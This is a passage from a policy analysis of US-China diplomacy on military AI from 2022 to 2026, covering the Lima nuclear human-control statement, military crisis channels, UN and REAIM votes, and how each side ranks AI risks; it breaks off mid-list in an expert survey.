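The leaders also made a broader statement about military AI in Lima. According to the American readout, they stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". According to the Chinese foreign ministry's overview, they called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing AI for the military domain. The two versions are similar, and both would be hard to verify, especially the Chinese one, because it refers to an attitude. Neither government explained what would count as imprudent development.

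China's main readout omits the sentence on military AI. Han and Yang's Chinese text and the official English version in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* both include the nuclear clause but not the military AI one. The main readout also omits the need to address AI risks and make AI safer, although it keeps international cooperation and "AI for good". China confirmed all of these points in the spokesperson's overview the next day, but an official who read only the main readout would not learn that Xi had said anything about conventional military AI. The two governments' wording on this point differs slightly, so it belongs at the second level of the scale.

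### An AI warning and six minutes to decide

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports that enemy missiles will land in 15 minutes. Officers use some of that time to check the report and reach the head of state, who then has about six minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles arrive. The screen shows the system's conclusion, its 99% accuracy rate and three strike options, one of them marked as the best.

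The figure of 99% means that the system catches 99 out of 100 real attacks. Suppose that it also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how likely an attack was to begin with:

- In a quiet period, the chance of an attack might be one in a million on any given day. A million such days would bring about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.
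- In a severe crisis, the chance might be one in 1,000. A million such days would bring about 990 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 91% would be real.

These numbers are invented, but any warning system has this problem. To judge whether an alarm is real, the leader has to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm, and fear of the enemy at that moment may make the estimate far too high. Six minutes is also not enough time to find out how the software produced the warning.

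If the leader orders retaliation and the alarm turns out to be false, the country has started a nuclear war by mistake without violating the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. The statement is still a real safeguard, because it would prohibit a system that launches the missiles without human approval.

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. That reason for doubt did not depend on the warning system. If AI had already combined data from several sources and removed the inconsistencies, an officer in his position might find no such reason to doubt the warning.

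### Was it worth a year of negotiation?

The argument against the statement is that it took a great deal of diplomacy and changed nothing. The United States had made a broader promise two years earlier, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. In his 2026 essay, he acknowledged that the result might look like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person would argue for the opposite.

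Sullivan replied that nothing is easy to agree with Beijing. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart from its partner's position to accept the sentence. He also argued that the greater danger would come later, if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in this area. In Lima he called human control a good way to "start somewhere" and suggested that the two countries could build on it.

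Sullivan helped negotiate the statement, so he would be expected to value it, but his point about Russia is a good one. China had declined to endorse the same idea in Seoul only two months before, and agreeing to it with Washington alone was a more visible step than joining dozens of other countries. However, a long negotiation does not prove that Beijing gave up anything important. A state that never planned to automate nuclear launches loses nothing by promising not to, and its promise is little evidence of whether it would accept limits on AI that it does want to use.

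The argument that the statement was a foundation depends on what followed. Sullivan admitted in Lima that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances about it. As of May 2026, CNAS was still recommending that working-level experts settle what human control of nuclear use would mean in practice. The statement was valuable as a precedent because it showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons and AI, but there is no public evidence that it had made nuclear forces safer by then.

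### Proposals to extend the statement

*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) contains the most detailed Chinese proposals. Sun wants to both widen and deepen the principle.

Sun proposes that China and the United States encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the nuclear statement, and that they jointly promote statements at the United Nations. Britain and France would be easy to persuade, since they joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022. Russia would matter far more because of its arsenal and its opposition to such language. Sun does not mention India or Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes. UN votes on AI in nuclear command have since shown wide disagreement among the nuclear powers.

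Sun would also extend the principle to other strategic systems "with high deterrence potential". That phrase needs a definition, which he leaves to Track II experts. Long-range conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons might qualify, but a military is unlikely to promise human approval for a system that has to react in seconds. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 would be even broader.

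Deepening the principle would mean assessing the risks of AI step by step. In the example of the six-minute warning, the satellite report, the assessment, the list of options and the launch order would each have its own rule. One rule might require a sensor outside the AI system to confirm an attack before anyone advises the leader to retaliate. Another might require the screen to show how often the system had been wrong. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic, and that both sides should also consider the benefits of AI. An AI system might recognise a false alarm that tired officers had missed. He therefore wants the two countries to find "red lines" that both can accept.

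AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed red lines for AI in nuclear command as a suitable subject for cooperation. CNAS's proposal for working-level talks has much the same aim. If officials adopted such rules, the Lima principle would move to the fourth level of the scale.

Sun's caution about official military talks makes that difficult. He expects little transparency about nuclear weapons in the near term and would leave much of the early work to people outside government. Those people can draft a rule, but only the people who run the warning centers know whether it would work in six minutes, and no defense ministry took part in the Geneva talks. Each country could adopt the rules without opening its command posts to the other, but the other would have to trust that it was following them.

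## 2022 to 2026: channels between the two armed forces

The armed forces were absent from the Geneva talks, but they have their own channels, the oldest dating from 1998. If one country's AI-enabled weapon malfunctioned near the other's forces, officers would probably try to explain it through one of these channels before anyone called the AI negotiators. The channels' record in past crises is the best available evidence of whether the explanation would reach the other side.

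### Who talks to whom

| Channel | Who takes part | How often | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | A US deputy assistant secretary of defense and a Chinese major general | Nominally every year | Plans for military contacts; disputes such as Taiwan and the South China Sea |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Officers of the US Pacific forces and the PLA | Usually twice a year, once at the level of generals and admirals | Unsafe encounters at sea and in the air |
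| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Defense officials and staff officers | Four meetings by November 2026 | How to reach each other in a crisis |
| Theater commanders' contacts | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the commander of a Chinese theater | A call in September 2024 and a meeting in late August 2026 | Lowering the risk of misjudgment |
| Defense telephone link | Senior officials or officers, by voice or video | On request | Crises and major military activities |

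The Chinese delegation to the policy talks comes from the Office for International Military Cooperation of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. The crisis group has drawn on a wider range of people. Officers from both countries' joint staffs, Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's Southern Theater Command attended its first meeting, held by video in October 2020, according to a US release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020).

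The telephone link is slower than most readers would expect of a hotline. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the rules both ministries accepted. The side that wants a call should normally propose it in writing 48 hours ahead, naming both speakers and giving the reason. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the advance notice, and another officer may take the call if the person requested is unavailable. Officials should discuss every proposed call once a year at the policy talks. The link belongs at the fourth level of the five-level scale because it is a procedure for talking, with deadlines and designated agencies. But it is voluntary, so either government can decline a call without breaking the rules.

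### Suspension and renewal

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded with eight countermeasures, three of them military, including the cancellation of meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) (Guo and Zhao 2024, *中美重启海上军事安全磋商对话*). At Woodside in November 2023, the two presidents agreed to resume high-level military contacts, defense policy talks and MMCA meetings, and to hold calls between theater commanders.

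The two countries' top officers, Charles Q. Brown and Liu Zhenli, spoke by video that December, and the policy talks resumed at the Pentagon on January 8–9, 2024. In statements on both meetings, quoted in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024), the Americans stressed open lines of communication and avoiding miscalculation, while the Chinese stressed equality and respect and urged Washington to take China's concerns seriously. In April the MMCA working group met in Hawaii, with about 18 people on each side.

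The recovery was uneven. In late 2024, China refused a meeting between the two defense ministers in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ministers next met in person on October 31, 2025, when Pete Hegseth saw Dong Jun in Malaysia. Hegseth then announced that the two countries would set up military channels, but most of the meetings that followed were held through existing ones. The 19th round of the policy talks took place in Washington on December 15–16, 2025, fifteen months after the 18th. According to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Alvaro Smith told Major General Ye Jiang that the Pentagon supported a wider range of communication with the PLA. The readout announces no new channel and does not include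 Ye's reply.

In late August 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang heads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait. No Chinese theater commander had been in contact with Paparo for two years.

On September 26, 2026, just after Xi's state visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported, in *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, that the announcement did not specify the memorandum's contents. It might create a hotline, set procedures for the existing lines or define which incidents require consultation. The White House did not include the memorandum in its list of summit results.

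The crisis group met in Washington on November 2–3. In a statement published by Global Times (2026), China's defense ministry called this the fourth meeting and said its purpose was to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation. The Pentagon's statement was more specific and mentioned additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The accounts are compatible, but neither sets out a procedure. By early December the memorandum was still unfinished because US administration officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

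### Have the armed forces discussed AI?

No public record shows AI on the agenda of any of these five channels. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) lists Taiwan, the Philippines, North Korea and Chinese support for Russia's defense industry. It does not mention AI, although the presidents endorsed the nuclear sentence in Lima two months later. The December 2025 readout of these talks does not mention it either. The published accounts of the MMCA rounds, the crisis group and Paparo's meeting with Yang refer only to safety, communication and miscalculation. The 2015 rules for the telephone link would allow a call about an AI failure, but no public evidence shows that anyone has made one.

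The subject could still have come up, since readouts omit a lot. In November 2025 the MMCA delegates discussed "typical cases of naval and air encounters", according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. Some of those cases may have involved drones. Even then, officers could have discussed a drone that came too close without discussing the software that steered it.

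The two governments seem to have kept AI separate from military communication. When Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok in January 2024, the American account listed the planned AI dialogue separately from military communication. In September 2026 Beijing included AI among eight summit results and announced the military memorandum separately. The US Treasury, rather than the Pentagon, leads the AI talks that resumed that year.

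### The MMCA as a precedent

The two defense ministers signed the MMCA, formally the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, in January 1998. UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026) calls it the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries. The agreement's preamble appeals to "the experience shared by professional mariners and airmen". The idea was that sailors and pilots could discuss safety even when their governments disagreed about who had a right to be where.

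Each year the delegates review how well crews have followed the rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, which the two ministries adopted in a separate memorandum in 2014. They then discuss improvements and choose topics for the following year. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they did all of this at the Shanghai round of November 18–20, 2026. The review allows limited checking, because each side can use its own record of an encounter to challenge the other's version. It is much harder to say whether the MMCA has prevented any accidents. A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in 2001, three years after the agreement was signed.

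The agreement has also not settled what the meetings are for. The Americans describe them as a way to reduce unsafe encounters. In its statement on the May 2026 round, quoted in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026), China also objected to "close-in reconnaissance and harassment". Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, told the South China Morning Post that nobody wants a collision, but that American forces that want to avoid one should stay away or fly less. In that view, making reconnaissance flights off the Chinese coast safer improves little.

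Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that dialogues like the MMCA survive when they meet regularly, keep a narrow scope and offer something useful to both sides. The events of November 2024 support their argument. MMCA delegates met in Shandong, China, around the time that China refused the ministers' meeting because of arms sales.

But the MMCA had the same qualities in 2022, and Beijing still cancelled its meetings. None took place between December 2021 and April 2024. A narrow technical channel can apparently survive an ordinary dispute, but not one that Beijing considers serious enough to punish by cutting contacts broadly. The MMCA's advantage after 2022 was that the two sides could restart an existing agreement. The United States has also suspended military contacts to punish the other side. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014) notes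 that Washington did so in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown.

### Calls that went unanswered

Regular meetings are one test of a channel, and a crisis is a harder one. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list several occasions on which Washington could not get a timely answer:

- In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
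- After the 2001 collision, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador.
- In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. It acknowledged the radio messages asking for the drone's return, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the telephone link.
- During Pelosi's visit in 2022, neither the US defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could reach his Chinese counterpart.
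- In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered its airspace, China's defense minister refused a call on the telephone link. His ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

Freeman and McFarland suggest several reasons for China's reluctance to use crisis lines. Chinese leaders believe the lines make American forces bolder near China. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give up some of that leverage. Finally, lower-ranking Chinese officers have little authority to speak. An officer who talks to the Americans before the leadership has settled its position, which may take days, risks being accused of acting under foreign influence.

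Much of this is inferred from behaviour and published writings, so it is uncertain which reason mattered most in any one case. The link worked in the autumn of 2020, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Beijing feared an American attack and wanted the information, and unofficial contacts had already passed its worries to the Pentagon. Chinese leaders may therefore be more willing to take a call that could rule out an attack than one about an incident they can use to put pressure on Washington.

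### Would a malfunctioning drone need a new channel?

Two of the failures above involved uncrewed craft. The balloon is the closer parallel to an AI accident, because Beijing said it was a civilian craft blown off course. Beijing had an innocent explanation to give and a phone line to give it on, but still declined the call, so more technical knowledge would not have helped.

If an American uncrewed boat in the South China Sea turned toward a Chinese frigate and stopped responding to its operators, the nearest American ship could warn the frigate by radio, and the Pentagon could request a call without advance notice. An ordinary naval officer could explain that the boat was American, that nobody had ordered the turn, and that the operators were trying to stop it, and could ask the frigate to keep clear. MMCA delegates could review the incident afterwards. A separate AI channel would add little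 during the incident, and might cause delay if officers had to decide which line to use.

The frigate's commander and his superiors would soon have questions that the officer could not answer:

- **Control.** Will the boat obey a stop command, or has it lost its link to the operators?
- **Spread.** Do other boats run the same software? A captain's mistake affects one ship, but a software fault could affect the whole fleet on the same day.
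- **Cause.** Did the software fail, did someone break into it, or did it do what its designers intended in a situation they had not foreseen?
- **Proof.** Which logs would show the answer, and would the United States release them?

These questions need engineers who know the system and its test results. Published descriptions of the delegations mention operators, staff officers and policy officials, but no software specialists. The two sides could add such engineers to the crisis group and agree in peacetime on a short notification form that covers these points. The form would suit the text-based hotline proposed by the risk expert Christian Ruhl and discussed by Freeman and McFarland. A Chinese duty officer could acknowledge a written message without replying to it, so he would not have to wait for a political decision.

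The existing channels are less suited to failures that don't happen at sea or in the air. If an AI agent broke into a military network, the MMCA would not cover it, and a general on the telephone link might not know whether his own side was responsible. Godek and Elmgren make a similar distinction. They propose adapting the MMCA, the policy talks and the telephone link for military AI in the physical world, and bringing technical and cybersecurity representatives into a new standing dialogue. That seems sensible, since a single new channel for everything would duplicate ones that officers already know how to use.

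Neither arrangement would help if the officer on duty were not allowed to answer. The unfinished memorandum could address this by naming officers on each side who may acknowledge a warning and pass on basic facts without waiting for their political leaders.

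## 2023 to 2026: what each country signed and voted for in international forums

Signatures and votes at international meetings are easier to check than readouts of the military talks, which contain only what each government chose to publish. At the meetings, both countries respond to the same text and a third party records their answers. Since 2023, governments have discussed military AI mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in the UN General Assembly, and in a Geneva expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, a 1980 treaty, restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The summit texts and the Assembly's resolutions are not legally binding.

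### The record

The table lists votes in favor, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and those for October 2026 from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The First Committee handles disarmament and votes on each draft before the full Assembly does. UN accounts usually name the countries that opposed a text or abstained, so a country they don't name may have voted in favor or missed the vote.

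| Date and forum | Text | United States | China | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, REAIM, The Hague | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed | – |
| 2023, US initiative | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Wrote it | Did not endorse | US: build consensus on responsible behaviour |
| November 2023, First Committee | First resolution on autonomous weapons (164–5–8) | In favor | Abstained | – |
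| September 2024, REAIM, Seoul | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse | – |
| December 2025, General Assembly | Autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained | – |
| December 2025, General Assembly | AI in the military domain (167–5–5) | Against, after voting in favor in 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | US: could lead to global control of AI |
| December 2025, General Assembly | AI in nuclear command (118–9–44) | Against | Did not oppose | – |
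| February 2026, REAIM, A Coruña | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | – |
| September 2026, Geneva expert group | Elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons | Did not block | Did not block | – |
| October 2026, First Committee | Call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons (163–5–9) | Against | Abstained | US: prefers a non-binding instrument. China: a binding one "when conditions have matured" |
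| November 2026, Geneva review conference | Two more years to develop an instrument | Did not block | Did not block | US opposed a commitment to binding rules |

### How the American vote changed

In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later, under President Trump, it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The 2025 resolution urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, and it set up a three-day exchange of views in 2026 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), but it did not limit any weapon.

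The American delegation objected to where the process might lead, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global system with central control over AI. The texts were similar, so the change of administration explains the change of vote better than the wording does. The American vote on autonomous weapons also changed from in favor in 2023 to against in 2025 and 2026. China abstained in all three years.

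This record suggests that the United States may not stand by a voluntary text it has signed once the president who approved it leaves office. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to ask whether any understanding they reach with the current administration would last beyond it.

### Voting against a principle one has already accepted

The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, the Assembly's first on the subject, is harder to interpret. It demanded human control and oversight of the command systems themselves, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The United States voted against it a year after Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France also voted against it, although both had joined the United States in 2022 in pledging to keep humans in control.

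These three countries may have rejected the resolution while still agreeing that machines should not launch nuclear weapons. The resolution covered all of nuclear command, control and communications, not just the decision to use a weapon, and it referred to eliminating nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers often dislike. Klare connects the American vote to the same hostility to global governance.

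China was not among the nine opponents, but the UN account does not list the 44 countries that abstained. Even a vote in favor would have committed China to little, because the resolution provides no way to check how any country runs its nuclear forces.

A similar difference in scope may explain why China refused to endorse the Seoul blueprint in September 2024 but accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima two months later. The blueprint called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, as the American pledge of 2022 did. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China has not explained its decisions, so this is a guess, but it fits the two texts better than a change of mind about human control in that time.

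### A Coruña: when neither signed

Both countries endorsed the first REAIM text, in The Hague, which mainly invited governments to develop their own policies for responsible military AI. Both declined to sign the outcome document of the third summit, held in Spain on February 4–5, 2026. According to RSIS (2026), it was the first REAIM outcome document that neither country supported.

According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies. The declaration contained 20 principles, including one affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side is better off refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better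 off if both accepted it.

That explains this refusal poorly, though it describes an arms race well. The principles were voluntary, and signing them would not have required either country to give up a weapon. Each country's decision also fits its own earlier behaviour, and neither needed the other's refusal as a reason. The United States had voted against an even milder UN text two months before, and China had refused to sign in Seoul even though the United States signed.

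Both countries' refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence of what they think of the principles. It doesn't show that they coordinated, or that they reject human responsibility, which American policy already requires of commanders. Dawn reports that 50 of the 85 countries at the summit did not sign on the day, and few of them can have been protecting a lead in military AI. Some only needed more time. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including Pakistan, a nuclear power.

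Support for REAIM fell at its third summit, where both the United States and China declined to endorse the text. More than 50 countries had endorsed the text from The Hague and more than 60 the one from Seoul. RSIS says it is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit, and thinks any further summit should move beyond outcome documents.

### Geneva, where either could have said no

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties, including the United States and China, can block a decision. When the talks produce a text, both countries have at least chosen not to block it.

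In 2023 the parties told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on its text that month. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

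The convention's review conference, which ended early on November 21, had to make the next decision. Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigners wanted rules within a year. Brazil and six other countries asked for formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters.

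The compromise gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Washington kept that question open but had wanted the experts to have more than twice as long. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the compromise a significant achievement and saying that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

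For the two countries, this only just reaches the third level of the five-level scale, a shared text, since they could accept it by staying silent and it commits them only to keep working. That is still more than A Coruña achieved. One reason may be that a state with a veto can let a process continue, knowing it can block the result later.

China's part in these talks is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly blocking treaty negotiations, and did not name China. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, supporting a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Nobody has forced Beijing to say what those conditions are, and as long as other countries block a treaty, China can support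 one in principle without finding out what it would have to give up.

### Binding law or voluntary practice

The United States prefers voluntary rules that each military applies to itself. The clearest example is the Political Declaration of 2023, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews of weapons, senior oversight of the most consequential uses of AI, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of these measures resemble those in the Pentagon's own directive, so the declaration asked other armed forces to adopt practices the US military said it already followed. A country that broke these rules would face criticism but no legal penalty.

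China's papers sound more ambitious. In 2018 it told the Geneva group that it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a December 2021 position paper, it asked countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, to avoid seeking absolute military advantage, and to keep weapons under human control. Its November 2025 arms control white paper takes broadly the same position. The phrase "prudent and responsible" also appeared in the presidents' sentence on military AI in Lima, which suggests that Washington accepted Chinese wording there, as Beijing had accepted the American wording on nuclear weapons.

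How much a treaty would restrict depends on what it counts as an autonomous weapon. The usual definition in the international debate, explained in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), is close to the American one. China would ban only weapons that have all five characteristics listed in its 2022 working paper, one of which is that nobody can stop them.

The ICRC's proposal makes the gap easier to see. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and all those that target people directly. Three examples show the difference:

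- A drone that hunts individual soldiers by itself and has a working off switch would be illegal under the ICRC's rules, although both national policies could allow it.
- A drone that selects and attacks only tanks would probably face restrictions from the ICRC, such as limits on where and for how long it may search. Neither national policy forbids it.
- A weapon with all five of the Chinese characteristics would fail every one of these tests.

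So the two governments might agree to ban the last of these weapons, with little effect on either army. A ban on the first would affect both armies more, and China's apparent support for binding law doesn't show whether it would accept one. Existing humanitarian law already applies to all three, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. The dispute is over whether to add rules specific to these weapons.

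### Who should write the rules

The United States and China disagree more sharply over who should write the rules for AI than over what the rules should say. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative opposed both global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organizations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly.

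Beijing's interest in the UN goes beyond weapons. In late October 2026 the First Committee passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, the fourth of its kind since 2021. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted by Yicai (2026), said the resolution called for a stronger UN role and urged countries to avoid restrictive measures that conflict with their international obligations. American export controls on chips are an obvious target. In November China also voted for a Russian draft on non-military AI, according to a TASS report carried by Nakanune (2026). The United States had objected to that draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

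The two countries have supported each other's texts on civilian AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and China co-sponsored an American-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI for sustainable development in 2024 (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). Beijing therefore probably does not refuse American drafts on principle. Military texts may be different because they could restrict forces that each country is building against the other.

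China's preference for the UN also has limits. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can veto a resolution. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold talks on autonomous weapons in New York, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. China abstained in October 2026 when 163 countries called there for negotiations on rules for these weapons.

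## 2025 and 2026: which risks the two sides put first

In 2024, the loss of human control over nuclear decisions was the only specific AI risk that both governments named in the same words. By late 2026, their statements had moved toward misuse, serious incidents and AI that escapes control. American and Chinese experts also give high priority to biological misuse, which neither government has named in its main public accounts of the talks.

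### What the governments named

American officials avoided committing to priorities before the Geneva talks. One told reporters to expect an exchange of views on "the technical risks of AI", according to Breaking Defense's *US China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024). BusinessLIVE's *US China to discuss AI risks* (2024) reports that a senior official would not "prejudge any specifics" when asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority. Semafor's *China and US hold AI talks in Geneva this week* nonetheless called military use a key focus for both countries, although neither government's account of the meeting mentions it.

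The governments held no formal talks on AI risk between Geneva and the Beijing summit of May 2026, so there was no official agenda in 2025. According to AI Safety in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not specify a subject. In September both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The Chinese account also mentioned preventing "misuse and abuse" and keeping AI under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

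The table covers bilateral statements from May 2024 to mid-November 2026, before the leaders met in Shenzhen. A dash means the risk does not appear in the statements described here or in the earlier account of Lima, though officials may have raised it in private.

| Risk | United States | China | Named by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | 2024: human control, in Lima | 2024: the same sentence | Yes, in 2024 |
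| Conventional military AI | 2024: "prudent and responsible" development | 2024: a "prudent and responsible attitude" | Yes, in 2024, in slightly different words |
| Loss of control | 2026: human judgment must stay "firmly in command" | 2026: AI must stay under human control | Yes, in 2026, in different words |
| Access by non-state actors | 2026: Bessent's stated aim in May | 2026: "misuse and abuse", without saying by whom | Only in part |
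| Cyberattack | – | – | No |
| Biology | – | – | No |

The American wording on loss of control comes from a speech Bessent gave on November 10, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. His phrase is close to Beijing's but may not mean the same thing. War on the Rocks notes that China sees AI's dangers partly as a matter of regime and party security, so "human control" in a Chinese text could include political control over what a system tells its users.

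Bessent's aim in May of keeping strong models from terrorists is the clearest priority either government has stated, but pursuing it would affect the two countries unevenly. One way to do this is to stop releasing model weights, and American critics already blame Chinese companies for spreading open-weight models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, among other things. Beijing can therefore share the concern about terrorists and still oppose limits on releasing weights.

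The Straits Times' preview, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, does list infrastructure hacking and help with bioweapons among the shared concerns, but the list is the reporters' own and not an agreed agenda.

Chinese experts have been more specific than their government. AI Safety in China summarised several of their articles from May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua ranked the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors first, naming both cyber security and biosecurity. Cai's list included cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and nuclear command, but not biology. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, wrote that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, among others.

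Some American writers proposed a similar order of priorities. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued for starting with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They wrote after Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a powerful model, had raised security concerns. In a July 2026 discussion with R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Brookings also described AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns.

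### How experts ranked the topics

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at GovAI, a research group on AI policy, surveyed two groups of experts and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues on it. He asked them to rate 12 possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5 on two questions:

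- **Feasibility.** How likely is a dialogue between the governments to make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such dialogues fail?
- **Value.** How important is the topic for reducing serious risks from advanced AI?

Both groups considered cooperation valuable but disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, where the governments had already agreed on a sentence, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

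When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or near-future models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
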